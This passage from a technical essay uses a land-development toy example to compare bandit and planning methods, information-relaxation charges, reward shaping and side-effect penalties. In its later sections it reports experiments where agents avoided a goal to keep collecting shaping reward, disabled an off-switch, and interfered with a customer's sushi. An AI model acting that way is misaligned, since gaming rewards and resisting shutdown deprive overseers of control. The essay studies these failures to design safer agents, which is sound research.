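In the news version, developing has an average reward of 2. An owner who draws the good hypothesis expects 10, so the charge for developing is 10 − 2 = 8. Under that hypothesis, waiting leads to good news, and the undeveloped valley is then worth 10. Before the news, its average value next period is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the charge for waiting is 0.9 × (10 − 6) = 3.6. The same calculation for the bad hypothesis gives negative charges, which are refunds.

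| Hypothesis drawn | Action | Score before charge | Charge | Score after charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Develop | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Good | Wait | 9 | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| Bad | Develop | −10 | −12 | 2 |
| Bad | Wait | 0 | −5.4 | 5.4 |

Developing scores 2 and waiting scores 5.4 whichever hypothesis the owner draws. These are the exact values, so the owner always waits. Min and colleagues prove that, for bandits in general, the ideal charge gives every action its Bayes-optimal value in every drawn future. In the no-news version, developing scores 2, waiting 3.96 and surveying 4.4, again in both draws.

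Unlike in ordinary Thompson sampling, the size of a possible loss now affects the choice. If a bad development would lose 1,000, developing scores −394 in both draws.

The ideal charge is not a bonus for preservation. After a good draw it lowers the score for developing by more than the score for waiting, but after a bad draw it raises the score for developing by more. A fixed penalty on development would push the same way in both cases. (The charge of 3.6 equals the valley's quasi-option value only because the possible gain and loss are the same size.)

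To calculate these charges, we needed to know that the undeveloped valley would be worth 10 after good news and 0 after bad. Such values are easy to find in this example, but in general finding them means solving the Bellman equation for every belief the agent might reach next. An agent that had those values could choose the best action without the charges. Min and colleagues therefore call the ideal charge intractable and use it as a guide to charges that are easier to compute.

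### Charges the agent can afford to compute

They propose three charges between the two extremes.

- **Limited observations.** The agent plans with the estimate of each arm that it could form from the pulls it has left, instead of the arm's true average. With one pull remaining it picks the arm that looks best today, which is optimal, whereas Thompson sampling would still explore.
- **Rewards only.** The agent pays for knowing its rewards but not for knowing what it will learn. This is the first half of the ideal charge.
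- **Rewards and approximate learning.** The agent pays for both, but replaces $V^*$ with the average value of knowing the truth, which is easier to compute.

Another method, the index policy, applies the last of these penalties to one arm at a time. For each arm, it finds the guaranteed reward at which the arm is barely worth trying, then pulls the arm for which that reward is highest.

Min and colleagues tested the methods on simulated bandits, averaging over 20,000 runs. The last column of the table covers bandits whose arms had very different amounts of noise in their rewards. One observation was enough to estimate the least noisy arm's average reward to within about 0.1, but the noisiest arm needed 10,000 observations.

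| Method | Regret, two arms, 200 pulls | Regret, ten arms, 500 pulls | Regret, five unequally noisy arms, 500 pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 3.45 | 23.59 | 121.99 |
| Limited observations | 3.17 | 22.08 | 103.03 |
| Rewards only | 2.87 | 19.54 | 89.59 |
| Rewards and approximate learning | 2.70 | not run | not run |
| Index policy | 2.29 | 13.62 | 100.20 |
| Information-directed sampling | 2.43 | 14.67 | 94.63 |
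| Exact planning | 2.24 | not run | not run |

The improvement is small with two arms, where Thompson sampling is already close to optimal. It is larger when the agent can learn about some arms faster than others, because Thompson sampling ignores this difference. In the test with such arms, a variant of the index policy cut regret to 72.43. But better charges take longer to compute. A single two-armed run took 0.017 seconds with Thompson sampling and 29.5 seconds with the charge for rewards and approximate learning.

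Each charge also gives an upper bound on what any agent could earn. With the unequally noisy arms, the best method earned 88% of what an agent that knew the truth would earn. It earned 94% of the tighter bound from the rewards-only charge, so about half of its shortfall against the agent that knew the truth was unavoidable.

Min and colleagues prove that the bounds for the first two charges get steadily tighter, but not that the agent's earnings improve in the same order. They interpret a bound's looseness as a measure of over-optimism. An over-optimistic agent plans for a future in which it earns more than any real agent could, as Thompson sampling does in the valley.

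### Half a correction

We can apply two of these charges to the valley, although Min and colleagues designed them for bandits. Under the rewards-only charge, developing scores 2 after either draw. In the news version, waiting scores 9 after a good draw, because the owner foresees good news and the charge deducts nothing for that foresight. After a bad draw, the owner foresees bad news and a valley worth nothing, so waiting scores 0.

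The owner therefore develops only after drawing the hypothesis in which development loses money. This is perverse, but it earns more than Thompson sampling because the owner develops with probability 0.4 instead of 0.6. The expected payoff is 0.6 × 5.4 + 0.4 × 2 = 4.04.

| Method | News, loss of 10 | No news, loss of 10 | News, loss of 1,000 | No news, loss of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 3.36 | 1.875 | −234 | −369 |
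| Rewards only | 4.04 | 3.44 | 5.4 | 4.125 |
| Rewards and approximate learning | 5.4 | 4.4 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Exact planning | 5.4 | 4.4 | 5.4 | 4.4 |

Correcting only for rewards prevents the disasters in the last two columns, since the owner now weighs the average payoff of developing. The correction that also covers learning gives the right choice in every column, because the news and the survey both settle the question completely, and a fully informed owner gets the same value from the approximation as from $V^*$.

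The approximation is no longer exact if waiting brings only the single report that is right 90% of the time. Waiting then scores 4.78 when the drawn future contains a favourable report and 4.11 when it contains an unfavourable one, instead of 4.5 in both cases. The owner still waits, because developing scores 2.

### When the budget runs out

*Improving Thompson Sampling via Information Relaxation for Budgeted Multi-armed Bandits* (Jeong and Min, 2024) applies the method to an agent that can lose options permanently. Each arm has a price, and play ends when the agent can't afford another pull. Standard Thompson sampling for this problem draws an average reward for each arm and pulls the arm with the highest ratio of reward to price. It ignores the remaining budget, so it keeps exploring even when too little is left to use what it learns.

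The ideal charge again contains the Bayes-optimal value, which now depends on both the agent's beliefs and its remaining budget. The charges that are easier to compute also reflect the budget, because the agent plans only sequences that fit within it.

Jeong and Min report these reductions in regret compared with the standard version.

| Method | Two arms | Five arms | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
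| Limited observations | 8% | 6% | 16% |
| Rewards only | 18% | 15% | 50% |
| Rewards and approximate learning | 44% | not run | not run |
| Index policy | 51% | 48% | 75% |

In the advertising test, a simulated company divided $75,000 among campaigns in six regions, with prices and click rates based on real auction data. The index policy's improvement was worth about $10,000. The upper bound showed that no method could have reduced regret by more than 89%.

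This is better evidence than the ordinary bandits provide that such charges help when choices have lasting consequences. But each pull has a known price and uses only part of the budget, and the agent can still choose any arm it can afford. Unlike the valley's owner, an agent that spends badly at first can do better with the rest of the money.

### Added rewards as corrections

Researchers often add artificial rewards to guide a learning agent, for example for visiting new places or getting closer to a goal. Lidayan and colleagues treat such rewards as corrections to an agent's estimates of the Bayes-optimal value. They show that an agent's expected shortfall from the Bayes-optimal return is the discounted sum, over the steps it actually takes, of

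$$V^*(s,b)-Q^*(s,b,a),$$

the difference between the best available value and the value of the action it chose. An added reward helps if it shifts the agent towards actions with a higher $Q^*$. In the news version of the valley, developing at once has a gap of 5.4 − 2 = 3.4. Thompson sampling makes that choice with probability 0.6, which accounts for its entire avoidable loss of 2.04.

The Bayes-optimal value can be divided into two parts. The value of opportunity is what the agent's physical situation would be worth under its initial beliefs. The value of information is how much that figure changes because of what the agent has learned since. A penalty for straining a robot's joints concerns the value of opportunity, and a bonus for seeing something new concerns the value of information.

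In the no-news valley, the undeveloped land has a value of opportunity of 4.4. After the survey the land is worth 10 or 0, for an average of 6, so the value of the survey's information averages 1.6. On today's beliefs, surveying beats postponing by 2.6. The 1.6 is lower because the value of opportunity already includes what the best planner would go on to learn.

Once the valley has been developed and the payoff received, both parts are zero, so this measure assigns no value to information that comes too late. Lidayan and colleagues similarly note that an agent rewarded for unpredictable observations may watch a randomly changing television forever without learning anything useful.

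The two parts suggest what kind of reward an agent needs. Many common learning algorithms, such as Q-learning and policy gradient methods, act roughly as if their beliefs will never change, so they undervalue information. Lidayan and colleagues think this is why novelty bonuses are so popular. But a bonus helps only if it matches the agent's error. A reward for leaving the valley alone, for example, would make QMDP's error worse.

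### The only form that is always safe

An added reward can also make an agent plan badly when it would otherwise have planned well. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of reward that avoids this in ordinary decision processes. The designer gives each state a number $\phi$, called its potential, and the added reward is the discounted potential of the state the agent enters minus the potential of the state it leaves.

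Lidayan and colleagues extend this to agents that are still learning, by letting the potential depend on the agent's whole history $h_t$, and therefore on its beliefs. The added reward is

$$F=\gamma\,\phi(h_{t+1})-\phi(h_t).$$

Over the agent's lifetime, each potential is added once and subtracted once with the same discount. If the potential stays bounded, everything cancels except the starting value:

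$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\phi(h_{t+1})-\phi(h_t)\big]=-\phi(h_0).$$

Every policy loses the same amount, so the Bayes-optimal policy is still the best. The converse has also been proved. Any added reward that doesn't have this form makes a worse policy look best in at least one problem, though it may be harmless in many others.

*Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows* (2022) illustrates how easily a sensible-looking reward breaks the rule. In the paper, an agent tries to reach the source of a smell as quickly as possible. If it were rewarded each time it detected the smell, it would no longer be looking for the fastest route.

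Lidayan and colleagues found the same problem in a two-armed bandit where one arm gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. They used meta-reinforcement learning to train a network that had ten pulls per bandit. Early in training it explored too much, so they tried encouraging it to keep pulling the first arm that gave a reward. When they used the number of such pulls as a potential, the network learned faster and still reached the best strategy. When they added the same number directly to the reward, the network never reached that strategy, and it kept pulling the worse arm if that arm was the first to give a reward.

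In the Mountain Car task, a car has to back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other. The agent loses a point per step until it reaches the goal. The researchers tried three added rewards based on the car's distance from the bottom of the valley.

- **Distance as a direct reward.** The car got further early on, but it eventually learned to avoid the goal so that it could go on collecting the reward.
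- **Current distance as a potential.** The car still learned to reach the goal, but no faster than without the added reward. Rolling back down took away what it had gained by climbing.
- **Greatest distance so far as a potential.** The car explored further, learned to reach the goal sooner and didn't avoid it.

The last design relies on a separate theorem for agents that learn a policy over many episodes. The theorem requires a potential that is bounded and never falls during training. A count of places visited meets that condition, but a count of options still available doesn't, because an irreversible action lowers it. Neither experiment included such an action, because the bandit's arms stayed available and the car could always start again.

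### Why Thompson sampling ignores the potential

The property that makes these rewards safe also makes them useless for correcting Thompson sampling. Suppose the valley has potential $\phi$ while it is intact and 0 once it has been developed. An owner who draws the good hypothesis scores developing at once as

$$10+0.9\times0-\phi=10-\phi.$$

Waiting one period and then developing scores

$$(0.9\phi-\phi)+0.9\,(10-\phi)=9-\phi.$$

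Developing still scores higher by 1, however large the potential. After a bad draw, developing scores $-10-\phi$, while never developing scores $-\phi$, because it loses a tenth of $\phi$ in every period and those losses have a present value of $\phi$. The owner therefore still develops with probability 0.6 in the first period.

Letting the potential depend on beliefs doesn't change this. All the later potentials cancel, leaving only the potential of the owner's starting belief, which is the same whichever action comes first. The same argument applies to posterior-mean planning and QMDP as long as they solve their simplified problems exactly. All their scores fall by the same amount, so they make the same mistakes as before.

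The ideal information charge does change Thompson sampling's choice because it doesn't cancel in this way. It compares the value of the agent's next belief with the average value expected under its actual beliefs, which allow for the chance that the draw is wrong. After a good draw, the charge lowers the value of developing by 8 and the value of waiting by only 3.6. A flat penalty for developing could change the choice too, but it isn't potential-based, so it would also mislead an exact planner in some valleys.

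### Help for planners that can't look far ahead

The cancellation is incomplete if the planner looks only $k$ steps ahead. The term $\gamma^k\phi(h_k)$ remains at the end of its plan and serves as an estimate of the value of everything beyond that point. A good potential can therefore make a short search behave like a longer one.

The next table gives the scores for a planner that looks only one step ahead in the valley. The flat potential is 5 while the valley is intact. The belief-based potential is what the owner would earn by making a final decision immediately: 2 today, 10 after good news and 0 after bad news.

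| First action | No potential | Flat potential | Belief-based potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop | 2 | −3 | 0 |
| Wait, news version | 0 | −0.5 | 3.4 |
| Wait, no-news version | 0 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Survey, no-news version | −1 | −1.5 | 2.4 |

Without a potential, the planner again develops at once. With the flat potential it waits, which is right in the news version and earns 5.4. In the no-news version it waits forever and earns 0, when developing would have earned 2. The belief-based potential leads to the right choice in both versions, because the extra term has the same effect as a second step of search.

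*Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs* (Eck, Soh and colleagues) uses potentials over beliefs to improve planning without searching further ahead. *Reward Shaping for Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2015) adds such potentials to a search that takes the agent's own future learning into account. These potentials need no prior knowledge of the particular environment, and the paper reports significantly better learning on standard test problems.

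A bad potential can also mislead a short search, but Lidayan and colleagues prove that the resulting loss over a horizon of $k$ steps is at most $2\gamma^k\phi_{\max}$, where $\phi_{\max}$ is the potential's largest absolute value. For the flat potential of 5 in the valley, that limit is about 3.5 over 10 steps and 0.1 over 44.

The best potential would be $V^*$. A one-step planner would then score each action by its value minus the best action's value. In the news version, waiting would score 0 and developing −3.4. The olfactory search paper notes that planning would be unnecessary if $V^*$ were already known, so a designer has to guess a function with a similar shape.

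The potential's shape matters most for valuing information. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) describes an agent that gets unreliable signals about its progress through a task. The potential is the average, over the agent's beliefs, of a number that rises as the task nears completion. This rewards likely progress, but not finding out how far the agent has got, because the agent can't expect news to raise or lower that average before the news arrives.

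A potential of that kind for the valley would be 10 times the probability of the good case. It is 6 today and would still average 6 after the survey. A one-step planner would then score waiting at −0.6, surveying at −1.6 and developing at −4, so in the no-news version it would wait forever, as QMDP does. The belief-based potential in the table avoids this because its average rises from 2 to 6 when the owner learns the truth.

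## When does a simple preservation penalty help, and when does it do harm?

The exact corrections need the Bayes-optimal values, but a designer without those values can still add a preservation penalty, which lowers the planner's reward when it closes off options. The simplest version subtracts a fixed amount from the payoff of developing the valley. Unlike a potential-based reward, the penalty doesn't cancel out over a full plan, so it can change what a planner does. Whether the change helps depends on the planner's original mistake.

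The charge affects only the planner's scores. The earnings below are real payoffs, with the chance of +10 at 0.6 unless stated otherwise.

### A fixed charge

Suppose the charge is 5. Posterior-mean planning then scores developing now at 2 − 5 = −3, developing next period at −2.7 and never developing at 0, so it leaves the valley alone. In the news version, it replans when the news arrives and develops a good valley, because 10 − 5 is still positive. It earns 5.4 instead of 2, as much as the exact planner. Any charge between 2 and 10 has this effect. With a charge below 2, the planner develops at once, because developing still scores above 0 and postponing lowers the score.

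The range of charges that work is narrower if the same charge has to work at other probabilities too. A planner with a charge of $c$ holds back when the chance of +10 is below $(10+c)/20$, while the exact planner waits for news when the chance is below 10/11. The two rules agree at every probability only when $c$ is 90/11, or about 8.2. With a charge of 3, the planner develops too early whenever the chance is between 0.65 and 0.91. Finding the right charge required the exact solution, which most designers won't have.

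In the no-news version, the same penalty stops development but doesn't prompt a survey. The planner assumes it can't act on the survey's result, so it scores surveying at −1 and doing nothing at 0. The owner waits forever and earns 0 instead of 2.

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), which concerns AI agents that act on stored records, proves a general version of this result. Suppose an agent scores a check by how much it reduces the expected loss of one fixed action. That action's expected loss after the check, averaged over the possible results, equals its expected loss before the check, so the score is never positive and the agent never checks. The paper proposes scoring a check by the best decision the agent could make afterwards.

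A fixed charge below 10 doesn't change what a Thompson sampling agent does. With a charge of 5, an agent that draws the good hypothesis values developing now at 10 − 5 = 5 and developing next period at 4.5. The charge is the same whenever it develops, so waiting only delays the profit. An agent that draws the bad hypothesis wouldn't have developed anyway. Thompson sampling therefore still develops with probability 0.6 in the first period and earns 3.36 with news and 1.875 without. An optimist, which always plans for the good case, also still develops at once.

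A charge above 10 stops both of them, but it also prevents development even after the owner learns that the valley is good, so they earn 0 in both versions. If a bad development would lose 1,000, earning 0 is an improvement for Thompson sampling, which otherwise loses 234 or 369 on average. A designer could get the same result by removing the option to develop.

QMDP already waits in both versions, so a fixed charge can only do harm, by stopping development at higher probabilities.

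The charge can also make the exact planner do worse. In the no-news version, the planner would incur the charge after a favourable survey, so it values surveying at $4.4-0.54c$. This value is negative when the charge $c$ is above about 8.1, and the planner then neither surveys nor develops. The charge of 8.2 that suits posterior-mean planning in the news version is just large enough to cause this.

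### A charge that lapses

The charge could instead depend on the owner's beliefs and end once the owner knows the truth. Arrow and Fisher presented quasi-option value as roughly this kind of correction, a tax on developing now for a decision maker who ignores what they might learn later.

Thompson sampling plans as if the truth will be known, so suppose its plan assumes that the charge $c$ will be gone next period. After a good draw, developing now scores $10-c$ and waiting to develop scores 9, so a charge above 1 makes it wait. In the news version the charge does lapse, and the owner earns 5.4 instead of 3.36. Under posterior-mean planning, a charge above 0.2 would be enough, because the estimated profit is 2 rather than 10 and delay therefore loses less.

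In the no-news version, the agent is wrong to expect the charge to lapse. Surveying scores 8 after a good draw, less than the 9 for waiting, so the agent waits, learns nothing and faces the same charge the next day. Earnings fall from 1.875 to 0 because the agent makes QMDP's mistake of expecting to learn the truth without gathering information.

The agent would do better if it recognised that surveying ends the charge but waiting alone doesn't. A charge above 2 would then make it survey after a good draw, and it would earn 4.125. But recognising this requires the agent to predict how its own beliefs will change, which Thompson sampling was meant to avoid.

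*Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) makes a related criticism of earlier penalties, which mark down every plan that would eventually have a large impact, even if the agent would learn more about its reward before acting. Its method instead calculates a plan's value without the penalty and subtracts the penalty only when the agent chooses its next action.

If the penalty $c$ for developing the valley stayed fixed, then after good news developing would score $10-c$, while waiting would score 9 because the plan leaves out tomorrow's penalty. With any $c$ above 1, the owner would plan every day to develop the valley tomorrow and never do it. The penalty therefore has to shrink as the owner learns. The paper's penalty is for losing the ability to pursue rewards that might be the true one, so it can change as the agent rules some of them out.

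### Counting the same benefit twice

Even a penalty equal to the quasi-option value can mislead a planner that already accounts for learning. Suppose the chance of +10 is 0.93 in the news version. Developing now is worth 8.6 and waiting for the news is worth 0.9 × 9.3 = 8.37, so the exact planner develops. Waiting without learning would be worth 0.9 × 8.6 = 7.74, so the quasi-option value is 8.37 − 7.74 = 0.63. Subtracting this penalty from the value of developing leaves 7.97, which is less than 8.37, so the planner wrongly waits.

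A penalty of 0.63 for developing before the news arrives lowers the value of developing now to 7.97 for every planner that averages over its beliefs. Posterior-mean planning values waiting at 7.74, so it correctly develops. QMDP and the exact planner value waiting at 8.37, so they wrongly wait. Their 8.37 already includes the benefit of learning, which the penalty counts a second time. If the penalty always equals the quasi-option value, QMDP and the exact planner make this mistake whenever the chance of +10 is between 10/11 and 0.95.

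The mistake is easier to see if we separate the effect of postponement from the value of new information, as *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* does. In this example, postponement reduces value by 0.86 and new information adds 0.63, so waiting loses 0.23 overall. Quasi-option value includes only the value of the information, so it is the right penalty only for a planner that has already accounted for the effect of delay but not for what it would learn by waiting.

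The penalty reduces the exact planner's earnings by only 0.23 here, less than 3%. QMDP can lose far more. With a 0.93 chance and no news, it would develop at once and earn 8.6 without the penalty, but the penalty makes it wait forever and earn 0.

A permanent charge of 0.63 wouldn't change either planner's choice in the news version, because it would also reduce the value of developing after the news. Only a permanent charge above about 1.4 would make them wait when they shouldn't.

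The table gives average earnings when the chance of +10 is 0.6. The lapsing charge ends when the owner learns the truth, which Thompson sampling and the optimist both expect to happen by the next period, whatever action they take.

| Planner | Version | No charge | Fixed charge of 5 | Lapsing charge of 5 | Fixed charge of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior-mean planning | News | 2 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0 |
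| Posterior-mean planning | No news | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| QMDP | News | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0 |
| QMDP | No news | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thompson sampling | News | 3.36 | 3.36 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Thompson sampling | No news | 1.875 | 1.875 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimism | News | 2 | 2 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Optimism | No news | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact planning | News | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Exact planning | No news | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 0 |

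### Penalties for side effects

The best-known preservation penalties come from research on side effects, meaning damage an agent does because its reward function doesn't mention it. For example, a robot rewarded only for carrying a box across a room may break a vase on the way. The designer can't list everything the robot should leave alone, so the penalty protects options in general.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure how many states an action puts out of reach:

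$$d(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{s\in\mathcal S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big).$$

Here $\mathcal S$ is the set of states, $R(x;y)$ measures how easily the agent can reach state $y$ from state $x$, and $s_t$ is the agent's actual state. The baseline $s'_t$ is the state the agent would be in if it had done nothing instead of taking its last action. The penalty subtracts $\beta$ times this measure from the agent's reward.

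We can treat the valley as having two states, undeveloped and developed. The owner can reach both before developing the valley, but only the developed state afterward. If we ignore how long it takes to reach a state, developing puts half of the states out of reach, so the penalty for developing is always $\beta/2$. Any $\beta$ between 4 and 20 would fix posterior-mean planning in the news version and leave Thompson sampling unchanged.

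The experiments used Q-learning in small grid worlds. In one, the agent had to push a box out of its way. A simpler penalty for being unable to return to the baseline failed because it was the same for every way of moving the box. With relative reachability, the agent took a slightly longer route that didn't trap the box in a corner. In another experiment, a conveyor belt carried sushi to a customer. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took the sushi off the belt to stop the customer from eating it. It didn't do this when the baseline was inaction.

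Q-learning improves with experience, but it doesn't take future learning into account when choosing actions. The agent's estimates of reachability changed as it explored, while the penalty weight $\beta$ stayed fixed. Krakovna and colleagues chose $\beta$ by trying eight values and keeping the one that scored best on a measure hidden from the agent. A designer who doesn't know which side effects matter couldn't tune $\beta$ this way.

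The later paper *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) derives a similar term from the idea that someone may want the agent to do another task afterwards. The agent gets extra reward for being able to reach possible future goals, which are all treated as equally likely. Goals that would have become impossible under a baseline policy are excluded, so the agent has no reason to interfere with the sushi. In deterministic environments, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability, and the proof that it prevents interference also covers only those environments.

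In tests with Q-learning, an agent that calculated the future-task reward exactly avoided side effects in all three worlds where exact calculation was feasible. A neural-network approximation was less reliable. It reduced side effects from 2 to 0.53 per episode in a puzzle with two boxes, and from 3 to 1.04 in one with three boxes.

They set the weight on future tasks to the highest value that still let the agent complete its current task, or close to that value for the approximate version. This makes sense when the task is clearly worth doing. But if the valley owner's task is to develop, posterior-mean planning completes it on today's beliefs only if the charge is below 2, which is too small to make the owner wait. Tuning the weight this way assumes that development is worthwhile, but the owner still needs to find out whether it is.

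Attainable utility preservation considers how well the agent can pursue a set of auxiliary goals, rather than which states it can reach. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) compare the agent's ability to pursue each goal after an action with its ability after doing nothing. They penalise increases as well as decreases, because an agent that avoids being shut down becomes better able to pursue its goals. They rescale the penalty and multiply it by a weight $\lambda$. If developing the valley ends the owner's ability to pursue every auxiliary goal, the weighted penalty is $\lambda$.

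One version used Q-learning, and others planned nine steps ahead using perfect models. The full planning version passed all five grid-world tests, while the Q-learning version failed one by disabling its off-switch. Five randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough for the penalty to work. When $\lambda$ was above 1 and reaching the goal was worth 1, the agent never reached it, much like an owner facing a charge above 10.

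The planners with perfect models had no future learning to plan for. For Q-learning, Turner and colleagues prove that the penalty converges as the agent learns the auxiliary values. The limit is generally not zero, so the penalty remains after the agent's uncertainty is gone.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) scaled the method up to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. They trained the agent with PPO, a standard algorithm that adjusts a policy by trial and error, and used a single auxiliary goal. Across four tasks, the agent caused between 28% and about 75% of the side effects caused by an agent without the penalty. Its reward was higher on two tasks, about the same on one and lower on one.

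The penalty's weight rose during training instead of falling as the agent learned. When its final value was too high, the agent stopped moving. The paper also warns that the agent can still make serious mistakes during training, before it has learned to avoid them.

These results are good evidence that a general penalty can prevent damage nobody thought to specify. They don't show that it recovers option value, because none of the experiments let the agent find out whether an irreversible action would be good or bad before taking it.

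### Deriving the penalty from future learning

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies a problem closer to the valley example. In its model, the agent doesn't know the true reward function at first but learns it later. Until then, the best plan balances average reward against what the paper calls POWER, which is roughly the average reward the agent could get once it knew which reward function was true. If the agent has a fixed chance $p$ of learning the truth in each period, $p$ determines how much POWER counts.

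In the valley, an informed owner earns 6 on average if the land is still undeveloped. Suppose there is no survey and the news arrives with probability $p$ in each period. Waiting for it is then worth

$$\frac{5.4\,p}{0.1+0.9\,p}.$$

Waiting is worth 5.4 if the news is certain to arrive next period and 0 if it never arrives. It is worth more than the 2 from developing now only when $p$ is above 1/18. The right amount of restraint therefore depends on how likely the owner is to learn something, but a fixed penalty does not vary with that likelihood.

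### Recent penalties and barriers

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends attainable utility preservation to agents that can't fully observe the world. Its penalty compares the expected value of each auxiliary goal under the agent's beliefs before and after an action. This penalty is one of five objectives in a design for agents that accept correction and shutdown.

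The paper proves its results for agents that plan optimally, or nearly optimally, from everything they have observed, which lets them take future learning into account. Nayebi fixes the weights on the five objectives and leaves weights that respond to uncertainty for future work.

A penalty that compares beliefs can also count new information as an impact. Suppose an auxiliary goal scores 1 if the valley is good and 0 if it is bad, and a human tells the agent the survey's result. The expected score moves from 0.6 to either 1 or 0, an average change of 0.48, although the valley itself hasn't changed. The penalty would therefore discourage the survey.

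Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight on a similar penalty during use:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha).$$

The weight $\lambda_t$ rises when the observed loss $\ell_t$ exceeds a target $\alpha$ and falls after safe actions, and $\eta$ sets how fast it changes. This keeps the long-run average loss near or below the target if enough caution can always bring losses back down, which it cannot do when losses are permanent.

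In the valley, the weight would also respond to the wrong evidence. Leaving the land alone causes no loss, so the weight would fall every period. An owner using posterior-mean planning would eventually develop it without having learned anything. If the development turned out badly, the weight would rise too late to prevent the loss.

A barrier that blocks an action until the evidence is strong enough avoids this. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) applies one to AI agents whose stored information may be out of date or false. The agent keeps a set of plausible worlds and may take an action with side effects only if it is safe in all of them. Otherwise, it chooses a low-impact check that would rule out the worlds where the action is unsafe. If no check is useful enough, it holds back or asks for help.

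They tested the method in a simulator, with a target of at most 5% unsafe actions.

| Method | Unsafe actions | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the most plausible world | 41.2% | 58.8% |
| Barrier without checks | 2.5% | 44.7% |
| Barrier with checks | 2.6% | 97.4% |

The barrier alone works like a charge on development in the no-news valley. It prevents bad commitments but also many good ones. Adding an average of 0.55 checks per task recovers nearly all the lost successes. If the survey were available, the valley's owner would use it first, then decide correctly and earn 4.4.

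*CASEL* (2026), a method for agents that use software tools, penalizes risk by multiplying the estimated probability of an error by the severity of its consequences. If the penalty is too high, the agent can't act directly, but it can always verify first. Irreversibility limits how the agent may proceed, for example by ruling out a trial run in a sandbox, but it doesn't increase the penalty.

A charge of this kind would make Thompson sampling sensitive to large losses, which it otherwise is not. If a bad development would lose 1,000, the expected loss on today's beliefs is 0.4 × 1,000 = 400, far more than the 10 the agent expects to gain after a good draw, so the agent would wait. With news, the charge would fall to zero in the good case, and the owner would earn 5.4 instead of losing 234. Without news, the charge would prevent an average loss of 369, but the agent would still need a reason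 to survey.

*RLVP* (2026) reports that when agents were trained on a penalty alone, task success fell to zero in every run, because doing nothing avoids every penalty. The paper recommends keeping the reward for the outcome and adding a credit for the behaviour the designer wants.

In the no-news valley, a credit slightly above 2 for surveying would make posterior-mean planning, QMDP and Thompson sampling survey immediately, without any charge on development. Each would earn 4.4. The designer would have to limit the credit to the first survey, or the owner might keep surveying to collect it. The credit would also make the exact planner survey when the chance of +10 is 0.93, earning 7.37 although developing immediately is worth 8.6.

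### When the prior or the objective is wrong

One argument for simple penalties is that they also protect against errors that no planning method can fix. In the news version, an exact planner with the overconfident prior from earlier (0.95 when the true chance is 0.6) develops at once and earns 2 on average. With a fixed penalty of 5, it scores developing at 4 and waiting at 4.275, so it waits for the news and earns 5.4 on average.

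If the 0.95 is right, waiting earns 8.55 instead of 9. The charge therefore lowers earnings by 0.45 when the prior is right and raises them by 3.4 when the true chance is 0.6. It is worth adding if the designer thinks there is at least a 12% probability that the prior is wrong in this way.

A designer with that much doubt could instead put it into the prior, which would lower the chance of +10 from 0.95 to about 0.91. Below that, the exact planner waits even without the penalty. The penalty is useful when the designer can't correct the prior directly. *Photons = Tokens* (2026), on the economics of AI, similarly argues that flexibility is worth more when the current model is more likely to be wrong.

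In the no-news version, a fixed charge doesn't help with this prior because the planner never orders the survey. It develops if the charge is below 9 and gives up if the charge is higher.

This reason for a penalty can also conflict with correcting the planner. A penalty that makes up for ignored learning should disappear as the agent becomes confident, but a confident agent may still have a wrong prior. An agent that never considered the true possibility can't rule out a mistake by checking. Akewar and Ranjan account for this in their bound on unsafe actions. If the barrier fails 5% of the time when the agent has considered the true world, and the agent hasn't considered it 10% of the time, the bound rises from 5% to 14.5%.

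A permanent charge is easier to justify when the objective is wrong. Suppose developing the valley also destroys something worth 5 that the owner's reward leaves out. A charge of 5 corrects the omission. It should still apply after good news, and adding it for the exact planner isn't double counting. Turner and colleagues say $\lambda$ can be loosely interpreted as the designer's belief about how wrong the reward might be.

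The penalty still has to protect the right options. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that future-task rewards and attainable utility preservation protect the agent's own options. If developing the valley would dry up a neighbour's well, a penalty based on what the owner can still do might not count that loss.
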